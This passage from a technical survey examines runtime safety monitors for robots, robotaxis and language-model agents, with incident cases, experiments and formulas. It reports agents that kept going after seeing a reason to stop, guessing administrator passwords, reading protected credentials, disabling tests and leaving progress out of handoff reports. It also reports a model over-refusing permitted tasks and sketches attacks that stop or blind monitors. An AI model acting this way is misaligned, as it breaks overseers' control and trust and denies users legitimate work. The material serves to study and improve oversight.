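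Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. Here it was dangerous because a person was under the car, which the response evidently didn't take into account. The failure resembles one caused by an abstraction that is too coarse. If the software classed the event as an ordinary collision, a check for unseen states would not have flagged it, and a stricter halt policy that triggered the same pullover would have done the same harm.

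Two of Cruise's reports to the regulator about the crash left out what happened after the first impact, according to NHTSA, and the company later had to pay a $1.5 million penalty. A log that ends when the car first comes to rest has the same gap. It would show a collision followed by a successful stop, and a designer who relied on such logs would overestimate how safe stopping is.

Regulation can leave a similar gap. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from April, points out that the draft UN text didn't require a report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place to stop. Without such reports, nobody can estimate how often stopping is itself hazardous.

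### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) describes driverless Waymo taxis that stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped in the middle of a junction, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

These cars had encountered dark traffic lights before. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was young, and they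 had worked in smaller power cuts.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each answer takes two minutes, so they can handle 300 an hour. If 1,000 cars each send a request every five hours, 200 arrive per hour and waits are usually short. If a power cut raises that to one request per car every two hours, 500 arrive per hour. After an hour, 200 requests are still waiting, and a car that sends a new one has to wait 40 minutes at a dark traffic light. Each request may be reasonable for the car that sends it, but the calculation behind it doesn't account for other cars asking at the same time.

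Stopped cars can also block one another, as some robotaxis did that day, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that handles each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the worse possibility that hundreds of frozen cars could block the emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

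Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups. After seeing the effect of many simultaneous stops, it also announced a software update that tells cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation.

A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, affecting at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, according to a traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026). Many stood in the middle of the road. A Chinese retrospective, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Some of the cars were on the city's ring roads, and other vehicles rear-ended several. One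 passenger was stranded on an elevated road for nearly two hours and got no useful help from the car's SOS button or phone.

The police reported no injuries. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu still hadn't published the cause by September, so the company hadn't confirmed the lost-connection explanation. If it is correct, the cars used a fail-safe response where they needed a fail-operational one. A car that loses its connection on a ring road usually still has working cameras, brakes and steering, and could drive to the next exit or hard shoulder.

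China's regulators seem to have drawn the same conclusion. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to respond reasonably using its own onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails. The stoppage also caused a lot of lost work. Apollo Go suspended its service across Wuhan the next day, and its cars returned only in August, in outlying districts. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that China stopped issuing new licences for such vehicles nationwide. China allowed them again in July.

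As far as the companies have disclosed, none of these stops was a response to a monitor's list of unseen states. A case from November 2026 comes closer. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several Waymo cars couldn't get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and that the company paused its service in the city. The stops may well have been right, because a car that drives into water of unknown depth can strand its passengers somewhere much worse than a traffic jam. Continuing has caused failures too. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reported that over the Fourth of July holiday one Waymo car drove over a lit firework and caught fire.

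### Stopping a system on purpose

The power cut and the storm were accidents, but people can also create unfamiliar situations deliberately to stop a system that halts in them. This is a *denial-of-service attack*, one that merely makes a service unavailable. The attacker doesn't have to trick the agent into doing anything harmful and may not need to know how the monitor works, because many odd inputs could trigger a halt.

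An agent that answers a company's email reads whatever strangers send. If its monitor groups situations by the type of the agent's last step, as Cho and colleagues do, a stranger can stop the agent with a message that leads it to make an unusual kind of tool call. A message that only causes a garbled label, like the accidental ones in their coding data, might also stop it.

How easy such an attack is depends on the abstraction. If the abstraction is a list of facts, an outsider can create an unseen state only by changing one of those facts. A visitor to the kitchen can turn on the stove but can't easily change how long the robot has been away. If the abstraction uses narrow Q-value buckets, almost any change in what the agent observes could move a value into a different bucket. A designer who uses facts can mark the ones that outsiders control and check which unseen combinations they could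 produce.

Attackers can also choose when to trigger a halt. Stopping a car could kill someone if it is on a level crossing, but would achieve little in a car park. Similarly, an email that makes an agent halt does more damage if it arrives after the agent has cancelled a flight and before it has booked another. Repeated false stops may also wear down the people who respond to them, until they restart the agent without checking it or turn off the halt policy.

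Switching to the continue policy doesn't solve this problem. An attacker who can create unseen states can use them to freeze a random forest's forecast at a low value while the agent does something dangerous. For an agent that can send money or delete data, this is probably worse than letting the attacker stop the agent, as the halt policy does, but for an aircraft, stopping is worse.

### Agents that see a reason to stop and go on

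A language-model agent might notice by itself that something is wrong and stop, which would make a halt policy less necessary. Liu and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should do and another version in which a single changed detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask.

In some tasks, the reason appears only midway. A necessary tool keeps failing, two records contradict each other, or the data turn out to carry a restriction. Across 1,637 runs of this kind, the 17 models behaved as follows:

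| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped or asked | 62.6% |
| Saw the reason and went on | 27.6% |
| Never came across the reason | 8.6% |
| Acted before the reason was visible | 1.2% |

Nearly three quarters of the failures therefore happened after the warning had appeared in a tool's output. In one run, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content anyway. The share of runs in which the agent stopped ranged from 44% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 79% for Claude Opus 4.7. All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

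A model that completed the normal version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly in the other version. So a designer can't infer from an agent's good work that it will also stop when it should.

Telling an agent to be careful makes some models perform better and others worse. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to refuse or ask whenever a request was unclear, contradictory or impossible with the available tools, then counted the pairs in which a model handled both versions correctly.

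| Model | Normal tasks done, before → after | Correct stops, before → after | Both correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% → 84.7% | 44.0% → 75.1% | 40.1% → 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9% → 87.6% | 43.0% → 67.0% | 36.9% → 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1% → 56.4% | 79.0% → 92.9% | 59.1% → 51.2% |

The instruction clearly improved the first two models, which had stopped too rarely. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and with the instruction it refused or queried about 41% of the tasks it should simply have done, up from 19%. ProbGuard's halting tests showed the same tradeoff between finished work and safety, but here a sentence in the prompt sets the threshold, and nobody can tell what its value is.

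In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured more exactly how long agents continue after seeing enough evidence that they need help. They took 102 software repair tasks and added obstacles, some of which only a person could remove. In one example, the agent has to fix a file in a folder it has no permission to change. For each obstacle, they defined in advance which observations would be sufficient evidence. In the folder example, that could be a refused edit followed by a refused attempt to change the permissions.

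Without a dedicated way to ask for help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs with such an obstacle, on average by about the eighth step. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. The agents could have stopped honestly at any time, because the submission tool let them mark their work as unverified.

Some of those extra steps were unsafe as well as wasted. Agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials and disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected in these runs came after the agent had sufficient evidence that it was stuck. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, with at least one such request in 18% of its runs. Stopping once they had that evidence would have prevented harm and lost no work, since the agents couldn't have finished the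 task anyway.

Giving the agent a tool for handing the task to a human, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that hit the step limit from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share with unsafe requests after sufficient evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. But the agent still had to choose the tool, and one small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, did so in only 20% of the runs where a handoff was appropriate. For that model, Chen and colleagues added an external monitor that watched for the telltale pattern of errors and reminded the agent to consider its options. On a separate set of tasks, the handoff rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. After a handoff, a script removed the obstacle and let the agent resume, and the share of blocked tasks that the agent eventually solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The reminders had no clear effect on tasks without an obstacle.

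Those figures qualify the losses in ProbGuard's tests, where a halted run could not resume. Stopping loses much less work if someone can remove the problem and the agent can pick up where it left off. Stopping too early is still a risk. When the obstacle was temporary and would have cleared after two failed attempts, ten runs handed the task over with no work done, and nine of those were by GPT-5.6 Terra. That model's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

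An agent that hands off a task also has to tell the person what they are taking over. Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 3,149 of the agents' reports. Almost all named the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7% described the agent's progress incompletely, for example by leaving out which changes it had made or tested. In the flight example, the traveller needs that information most urgently, because they have to know whether they still have a seat.

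## What distribution shift does to each policy

Unseen states are usually rare while deployment resembles the conditions that produced the training log. When conditions change, unseen states can become common, and either policy may behave very differently than it did in testing. An agent can also become far more dangerous without reaching an unseen state, in which case neither policy takes effect.

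### Three kinds of shift

*New states appear.* The household robot moves from a one-room flat to a house with a porch and goes outside with the stove on. Only this kind of shift produces states absent from the training data, which trigger a halt under a halt policy and are ignored under a continue policy.

*Known states appear in new proportions.* Suppose 10% of logged episodes began with the stove already on, and 20% of these ended in a violation, compared with 1% of the others. The overall violation rate was 2.9%. If the household's habits change and half of all episodes begin with the stove on, the rate rises to 10.5%. The monitor's forecast for each starting state is still correct, so its warnings are still valid. But a manager who approved the robot because its violation rate was below 3% now has a robot with a rate above 10%.

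*Known states lead to new outcomes.* Suppose a robot on the porch has a 50% chance per minute of getting back to the kitchen when the floor is dry. The chance that it is still out after ten minutes is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If someone waxes the hall floor, the wheels slip, the command to drive forward moves the robot less far, and its chance of getting back falls to 10% per minute. The chance that it is still out after ten minutes rises to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

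The wax changes none of the three facts that the monitor tracks. If the log contains dry-floor trips to the porch, every state on the slippery trip also appears in it, and a monitor built from that log still forecasts a risk of about 0.1%. The ten-minute timer is the first tracked fact to differ from a normal trip, and by then the robot is in the unsafe state.

Q-value buckets have the same weakness if the agent can't observe friction. Its network computes the Q-values from the observation, so the same position and speed fall into the same buckets on ice as on dry asphalt.

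When an abstract state groups together situations with different risks, a change in how common each situation is can also change the outcomes for that state. For example, the state "stove on, robot out, less than ten minutes" omits the exact time away. If errands get longer, more of the robots in that state are close to the limit, so the state becomes more dangerous even though the floor, the stove and the robot have not changed.

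A check for unseen states misses all of this because it only compares the current state with a list, while the evidence is in how often one state follows another. On a dry floor, the robot would still be trying to return after five minutes on only one trip in 32. A monitor that compared its predictions with what followed could therefore detect the problem on the waxed floor about halfway to the limit.

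### Halting and continuing at three rates

A rising rate of unseen states affects the two policies differently. Assume for now that an episode has 200 steps and that unseen states arrive independently and last one step each. If an episode contains λ of them on average, a halt policy stops a share 1 − e^(−λ) of all episodes, which is the chance that an episode contains at least one. Under the continue policy, a share λ/200 of all steps is *unassessed*, meaning that the monitor's forecast does not account for the agent's current state.

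| Unseen states per episode | Episodes stopped by halting | Steps left unassessed by continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 0.015% |
| 0.3 | 26% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 95% | 1.5% |

When the agent would meet an average of 0.03 unseen abstract states in a full 200-step episode, a halt policy ends few episodes early. If distribution shift raises that average to 3, the policy makes the agent nearly useless, since the average episode ends after about 63 steps, but operators would notice this on the first day. Under a continue policy, the same hundredfold increase is easy to miss because the agent keeps finishing its tasks.

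The last column may understate the risk of continuing because it measures the share of steps, not the share of risk. If each unseen state has a 1% chance of leading straight to harm, the agent comes to harm this way, with no warning from the monitor, in about 0.03% of episodes at the lowest rate and about 3% at the highest.

### When unseen states cluster

Unseen states seldom occur independently. A new house, a broken sensor or an unusual customer tends to produce many of them in the same episode, which considerably changes how halting compares with continuing.

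If 1,000 episodes of 200 steps each have an average of three unseen steps, there are 3,000 unseen steps in total. If these occur independently, halting stops about 950 episodes. If they instead fill 15 episodes from start to finish, halting stops only 1.5% of episodes, while continuing leaves those 15 entirely unassessed. The share of unassessed steps is 1.5% in both cases, so a designer can't tell from this average which one applies.

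The 15 episodes may also be the dangerous ones, because whatever made their states unfamiliar may have made them hazardous too. Suppose half of them would end in harm if not halted, compared with 1% of the other 985. They would then account for 7.5 of the roughly 17 expected harmful episodes, or 43%. Clustering therefore makes halting better targeted, because the policy stops these 15 episodes instead of about 950. It misses the other ten or so harmful episodes, which contain no unseen state.

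This argument treats each stop as independent. But a shared cause can push many agents into unfamiliar states at once, as the San Francisco power cut did to Waymo's cars, and the stopped agents then block one another. A designer should therefore consider how unseen states are distributed across episodes and over time, as well as their average number.

### Why the log can't predict the new rate

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next episode comes from the same source as the logged ones. This assumption fails after a shift, and the log contains no information about the new source.

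Suppose engineers record 2,000 episodes of a robot in one-room flats and estimate that it meets 0.001 new states per episode. This estimate doesn't depend on where the robot will be deployed. If 5% of deployed episodes take place in houses with porches, and each of these contains one new state, the true rate is about 0.051, roughly fifty times the estimate. Recording another 20,000 episodes in flats would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 0.051.

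In an extreme example from Cho and colleagues, models could follow almost every step of new runs from the same dataset, but only between 0% and 51% of the steps in runs from a different one. Most deployments will shift less than this, because an agent that moves from fixing code to booking flights has different tools. But the high figure for familiar runs did not indicate how far it would fall.

SMARLA's evidence for the continue policy doesn't cover shifts either, because the test used the same agent and simulator as the log. Yet Zolfagharian and colleagues give changing conditions as a reason to have a monitor, because developers often train agents in simulators and then deploy them where the dynamics can change, so the learned behaviour may no longer be safe. They used a large and varied log to reduce the risk from unseen abstract states, and they leave retraining the monitor on newly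 seen states to future work. A large log leaves fewer abstract states unseen, but only under the conditions in which it was recorded.

Their method also assumes that the Q-value patterns that preceded violations in the log will precede violations in operation. A change in dynamics could break that assumption even if every abstract state were familiar.

### Experiments with changed readings and changed dynamics

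A separate *out-of-distribution detector* might catch what a check for unseen states misses. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction from earlier work between *sensory* anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, and *semantic* anomalies, which alter how the environment behaves. A fogged camera is a sensory anomaly and the waxed floor is a semantic one. Researchers usually create semantic anomalies by changing gravity, wind or the agent's body mass in a simulated task.

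In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on both types using LunarLander, a task in which an agent fires three engines to land a simulated spacecraft. They trained an agent until it landed reliably, fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes, and then introduced nine faults, one at a time, in 20 episodes each. Every fault began at step 166, and episodes lasted at most 500 steps.

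They scored each detector by comparing its anomaly scores after the fault began with its scores at the same steps of a fault-free run. The ranking score below is the probability that a faulty step gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each row shows the detector with the highest ranking score for that fault.

| Fault | Ranking score | Normal steps flagged when the detector catches 95% of faulty ones | Average steps until the alarm |
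|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled over time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 84.6% | 323 |
| Engine command that sticks | 0.919 | 50.9% | 45 |
| All movements enlarged | 0.927 | 17.0% | 297 |
| Movements gradually enlarged | 0.869 | 48.7% | 326 |
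| Movements enlarged only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 87.6% | 334 (no alarm) |

Four of the five sensory faults were easy to detect. The fault in the last row is the closest to the slippery floor because it changes the effect of only one action. The best detector for it was a group of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action, and report an anomaly when the prediction is wrong. This design suits the fault, but it never raised an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on normal validation data, which is very cautious. Lowering the threshold would help little, since a setting that caught 95% of the faulty steps would also flag 88% of the normal ones.

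Small changes are harder to detect than large ones. In the row where all movements are enlarged, the fault made each movement 2.2 times its normal size, and the detector's ranking score was 0.927. When Mittag and colleagues enlarged movements by 60%, the same detector scored 0.826, and at 15% it scored 0.608.

The stuck engine shows how a change in outcomes can eventually produce new states. The detector that ranked best on this fault flags situations that were rare in the normal episodes and does not use predictions. Repeating the wrong command presumably carried the lander to places it had not visited. A monitor based on abstract states might detect such a fault in the same way, but only after the agent had drifted off course. In the stuck-engine case, the alarm took 45 steps on average.

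These numbers come from one agent on one task, and Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of their benchmark. The results for sensory faults may also be too favourable. The researchers added those faults to recordings of normal flights, so the agent never had to steer by the false readings. The experiment shows that the corrupted readings look abnormal, but not how much time a detector would have before a crash.

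Aljaafari and colleagues are more optimistic about simple detectors. Their method summarises each recent stretch of readings by two numbers, its average and how closely the latest reading resembles the earlier ones. A previous detector computed 794 features for every reading. The simpler method was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than strong alternatives and used roughly 600 times less computation. The researchers suggest that many kinds of anomaly leave similar traces.

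That fits the results for noisy and missing readings in LunarLander, where a detector based on statistics of recent readings did best. But on the main-engine fault, the same detector scored 0.489, no better than chance. The method of Aljaafari and colleagues also uses only the readings, so it can't connect an odd movement with the action that caused it. For a robot on an unfamiliar floor, a detector that takes the action into account seems the better choice, although the LunarLander results suggest even this may not be enough.

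Robots that carry on in unfamiliar situations fail in several ways. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) tested detectors on robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Some robots made rapid, jerky motions, some retried the same action endlessly, and others fell back on "default" actions that didn't fit the scene. Checking whether the robot's successive plans agreed worked well for detecting jerky motions. Measuring how far the network's internal values lay from those produced by its training data usually worked better for endless retries and default actions. Only the two checks combined were reliable across tasks. A check for unseen states would probably miss the endless retries, as it would miss the coding agent's loops.

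For agents that call tools, checking transitions can reveal a shift even when every state appeared in the training data. Cho and colleagues replaced 10% of the steps in ordinary runs with other types of step from the same dataset. The altered runs contained no unseen states, but the share of steps that the model could follow fell to between 63% and 82%. Ranking runs by this share separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of at least 0.917.

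These experiments all measure whether a detector notices a shift, not whether stopping would have caused less harm than continuing. A test by Baheri and Wei comes closer, although it changed the agent rather than its environment. It also blocked individual actions, which is milder than halting. One filter treated anything missing from the log as impossible, and the adversarial agent always got past it. Another blocked any action seen fewer than ten times in the current state, and the same agent never caused harm through it. The careful agent completed 99% of its tasks with either filter. Baheri and Wei state that the guarantee of their own filter holds only if the environment, interface, permissions, abstraction and definition of harm all stay the same, so even a small change in the environment would void it.

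### One automaton for four language models

Developers often replace the language model inside an agent, and the change may not produce any unseen states for the monitor to report. Cho and colleagues built a single automaton, a map of states and the permitted moves between them, from customer-service runs by GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then replayed new runs by each model. The automaton could follow the runs of all four models, with a fitness of 1.000 in airline, retail and telecom tasks.

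The perfect score is partly a result of the design, because all four models contributed runs to the automaton. An automaton built from one model's runs follows the other models' runs slightly less well. Even so, the single-model automata shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions. The tools and tasks seem to determine which states exist, while the model determines how often the agent moves between them.

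When Cho and colleagues built one automaton from successful runs and another from failed runs, the two had the same structure. Success and failure in these tasks differed only in how often each move occurred. A company could therefore switch to a model that fails much more often and encounter few or no states absent from the training data.

The monitor's forecasts can get worse at the same time. Cho and colleagues trained a failure predictor on one model's runs and measured how well it ranked failed runs above successful ones, both for that model and for the other three.

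| Tasks | Same model, average | Different model, average | Different model, worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82 |

In the worst airline and retail pairs, the predictor was little better than chance on the new model. A continue policy offers no protection in these pairs because it relies on the predictor's forecasts, and a halt policy rarely triggers because the agent meets almost no states that are absent from the training data.

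These are failures to complete a task, and safety may behave differently. Baheri and Wei measured safety by running seven controllers in the same simulated file system and attacking some of the episodes with hidden instructions. The controllers were a scripted agent and three sizes of a language model at two settings each. Without a filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7%. Some of the unsafe runs probably passed through states that were missing from the careful agent's log, so a halt policy might have caught them. Neither experiment therefore shows a model becoming less safe without entering an unseen state, but this could happen. Suppose a robot left the lit stove at least once in the log, and its replacement does so five times as often. The list of states stays the same, but the kitchen becomes much more dangerous.

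### Testing for shift before release

Episodes held out at random closely resemble the rest of the log, so engineers should hold out whole scenarios instead. *SAFE* (2025), which trains failure detectors for robots, is a good example. It divides tasks into seen and unseen and reserves every run of an unseen task for the final test. Developers tune the detector on separate runs of the seen tasks.

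Engineers could build the household robot's monitor from episodes in flats and test it in houses. They should also hold out changes in dynamics, such as a waxed floor or a heavier load, since a new house may not involve any. For a customer-service agent, they could hold out one type of request, one tool or one language model.

*FailBench* (2026) warns that when researchers stage failures to test a detector, it can score well by recognising traces of how they did it. For example, if engineers create every dangerous episode by cutting power to the robot's wheels, the detector may learn to recognise power cuts rather than danger in general. Producing each hazard in several ways reduces this problem.

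Suppose the engineers run 500 episodes in five homes that the log doesn't cover. They let each episode continue past the first unseen state, in a simulator or under close supervision, and record whether a violation follows.

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an unseen state | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Episodes without one | 15 | 285 | 300 |

The table gives three useful numbers:

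- **The unseen rate** is 200 out of 500, so a halt policy would stop 40% of episodes in homes like these.
- **Harm after unseen states** occurs in 30 of 200 episodes, or 15%, compared with 5% of the episodes without one. Ignoring these states would be a mistake. Only violations that come after the first unseen state belong in this count.
- **Halts that would have averted nothing** number 170 out of 200, or 85%. The robot would stop needlessly between five and six times for each violation it might avert.

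The remaining 15 violations, a third of the total, involved no unseen state, so neither policy could have responded to them.

The 30 violations are an upper limit on what halting could prevent, because a stop may come too late or cause harm itself. To measure the net effect, the engineers can rerun the same episodes from the same starting conditions and stop the robot at the first unseen state. If 10 of the 200 stops leave a stove burning past the limit, halting prevents at most a net 20 violations.

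The number of scenarios matters more than the number of episodes. A hundred runs in one kitchen provide little evidence about the next kitchen, so 500 episodes across five homes are closer to a sample of five. If the engineers picked the homes at random and found no problem in any of them, up to 45% of all homes could still have that problem, at 95% confidence. With 30 homes, the limit falls to about 10%. The engineers should also report results for each home separately, because an unseen rate of 40% could mean that the problem occurs in every episode in two homes and never in the other three.

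The unseen rate may stay at zero in tests with changed dynamics, so the engineers need another measure, such as comparing the monitor's forecasts with outcomes. If the monitor forecasts an average risk of 2% on the waxed floor and 20 of 200 episodes (10%) end in a violation, its forecasts are too low by a factor of five.

They should also run the same episodes on a dry floor and compare the two at the same steps, because anomaly scores can rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong. In one detector that Mittag and colleagues tested, the scores rose towards the end of every flight. The detector scored 0.901 on average at separating the steps before a fault from the steps after it, but it also scored 0.812 on flights with no fault. When the researchers compared faulty and normal flights at the same steps, its score dropped to 0.539.

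The engineers can use a held-out scenario for an unbiased test only once. If they adjust the bucket width or the alarm threshold until the results in the five homes improve, they have in effect fitted the monitor to those homes and need new ones to test how it handles an unfamiliar house.

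## Responses between halting and continuing

Designers usually know enough about unseen states to do better than always halting or always continuing. A log may not show the robot opening the fridge while the stove was on, but nobody expects this combination to start a fire. Designers can block only the actions that might lead to harm, train the agent to avoid unfamiliar situations, or have the system switch to a recovery controller or ask someone for help.

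### Assuming the worst only where it could lead to harm

Baheri and Wei build their shield from a log and a list. The log records each state, the action taken there and the next state. Engineers write the list, which contains the next states that each action could produce, but not how likely they are. For example, engineers might specify that reading a file can give the agent confirmation or change nothing, but can't delete anything.

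The method first counts how often each listed outcome followed each action. It then surrounds these frequencies with a *confidence set*, which contains all the probabilities that fit the data reasonably well. The radius of the set is:

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here n is the number of visits used, m is the number of possible next states, R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one possible outcome, and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets excludes the true probabilities. Within the set, up to β/2 of the probability can move from safe outcomes to dangerous ones.

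Suppose the robot started back from the porch 1,000 times with the stove on, and 20 of those attempts passed the ten-minute limit. The estimated risk is then 2%. With two possible outcomes, 100 state-action pairs and δ = 5%, β/2 is 6.4 percentage points, so the calculation uses a risk of 8.4%. For a pair with too few visits, the set contains every split between the listed outcomes, so the calculation assumes the most dangerous outcome is certain.

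To combine these one-step risks over a whole task, the method works backwards from the end, a procedure called *value iteration*. Let Vₜ(s) be the worst-case risk in state s with t steps left. V₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and for any state that is not yet unsafe:

Vₜ(s) = max over permitted actions a, and over p in the confidence set for (s, a), of Σ p(s′) · Vₜ₋₁(s′)

The first maximum selects the action a malicious agent would choose, and the second selects the most harmful probabilities the data allow. The result is therefore an upper limit, at confidence 1 − δ, on the risk for any agent behind the shield. The method starts by permitting every action, then removes actions one at a time until the limit is no higher than a chosen level.

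The file-system test shows what this adds to counting visits. Its 4,000 logged episodes contain neither the early permission change nor the other route to harm, deleting something outside the production directory and then sending data out. Baheri and Wei built five shields from this log and tested each with the same adversarial and careful agents.

| Shield | Share of the 96 state-action pairs blocked | Did the adversary cause harm? |
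|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (treats estimated probabilities as exact) | 0% | Always |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0% | Always |
| Block pairs seen fewer than 10 times | 80.2% | Never |
| Bayesian estimate with 95% credibility | 8.3% | Never |
| Worst case over confidence sets | 4.2% | Never |

The worst-case shield blocked about four pairs, compared with 77 for the rule based on ten visits, even though it required 4,000 visits before a pair's frequencies were used. It could leave most poorly covered pairs open because none of their listed outcomes led to harm once the few dangerous actions were removed.

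The careful agent completed 99% of its tasks behind all five shields, so this test doesn't measure how much the extra blocking hinders an agent. It needs only the actions it had already used in the log. An agent that does the same job in a different order would attempt the 77 blocked pairs much more often.

Baheri and Wei then used the worst-case shield to screen tool calls from language models. When the shield blocked a call, the software asked the model for another, and it halted the episode at the fourth block in a row. Seven controllers ran 150 episodes each, and none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, the average rate of harm is therefore below 0.29%, and the rate for each controller is below 2%.

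Without the shield, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked episodes. With the shield, it caused none and still completed 55.3% of its tasks, the same share as without it. A model with 3 billion parameters completed 38.7% of its tasks with the shield, up from 3.3%. It had been changing permissions too early, and when the shield blocked that call, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Halting immediately would have prevented the harm but left the work unfinished.

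Blocking isn't this light in every environment. In a simulated grid where moves sometimes slip, Baheri and Wei's shield blocked 50.5% of the state-action pairs, partly because the method discards surplus data to keep its statistics valid. The certified upper limit on risk was 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. When they repeated the experiment with 200 fresh logs, the true risk never exceeded the certified limit.

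### What the worst-case calculation takes for granted

Most of the gain over counting visits comes from the engineers' list of outcomes. If they knew nothing about an unlogged action and listed every state as a possible result, the worst case would include harm, and the shield would have to block the action or an earlier step leading to it, much like the count-based rule. Leaving out an outcome that can happen, such as a visitor turning on the stove, is worse, because the guarantee then fails without warning.

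The other weak point is the assumption that HALT is safe, which could produce a bad shield in the kitchen. If the log contains no trips to the porch with the stove on, the method might let the robot go there and then permit only HALT, whose risk it calculates as zero, even though the pot would burn while the robot stood there.

Designers can correct this by listing "stove left on past the limit" as a possible outcome of halting on the porch. Then no action on the porch could be certified safe, so the calculation would have to block the trip to the porch. But the method would no longer guarantee that every state has a safe permitted action, so designers would have to check that the robot can't end up on the porch some other way.

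### Risk estimates that err on the high side

A monitor that only forecasts risk can use the same idea by reporting the highest risk that its data allow. In *interval hidden Markov models*, each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single number. "Hidden" means that the monitor receives only noisy observations of the true state, such as images from a plane's cameras used to locate vehicles on a runway. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn such models from simulated runs. Their monitor then calculates the highest risk possible within those ranges.

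The ranges start wide and become narrower as data arrive. Suppose a state has two possible next states, one of them dangerous, and the designer starts with a range of 1% to 99% for the probability of moving to the dangerous one, giving that range the weight of ten observations. If the logs contain N moves out of the state, k of them to the dangerous one, the new upper end is (10 × 0.99 + k)/(10 + N) and the new lower end is (10 × 0.01 + k)/(10 + N).

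| Logged moves from the state | Moves to danger | Range for the probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% to 99% |
| 90 | 9 | 9.1% to 18.9% |
| 990 | 99 | 9.9% to 10.9% |

A state with no data therefore gets a one-step risk of 99%, where a smoothed Markov chain would give 50%.

Skurka and colleagues prove that the monitor never underestimates risk if the ranges contain the true probabilities, and that the ranges eventually converge on them. But a range based on limited data can exclude the true probability. In the last row, sampling error is about 1.9 percentage points either way, so the true probability could easily be 11.5%, just above the range. Baheri and Wei's confidence sets have a stated chance of being wrong, but they are much wider for the same amount of data.

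The ranges mostly worked as intended. In a task where one robot observes another's position, a model with single probabilities underestimated the risk for almost half of the test runs, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Skurka and colleagues also built a system with regions that the simulator hardly ever reaches. Because it had only a handful of samples from those regions, the single-probability model sometimes assigned a low risk to very dangerous runs. The interval model's ranges stayed wide there, so its risk estimates stayed high.

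The interval monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate on one task, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary model, and learning for the largest task didn't finish within 12 hours. The monitor also needs a complete list of states and possible transitions. Its wide ranges allow for known states with few visits, but not for states the designers left out. When the researchers hid some variables from the learner in a snakes-and-ladders game, even the interval monitor underestimated the risk in some runs.

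### Training the agent to avoid what the log doesn't cover

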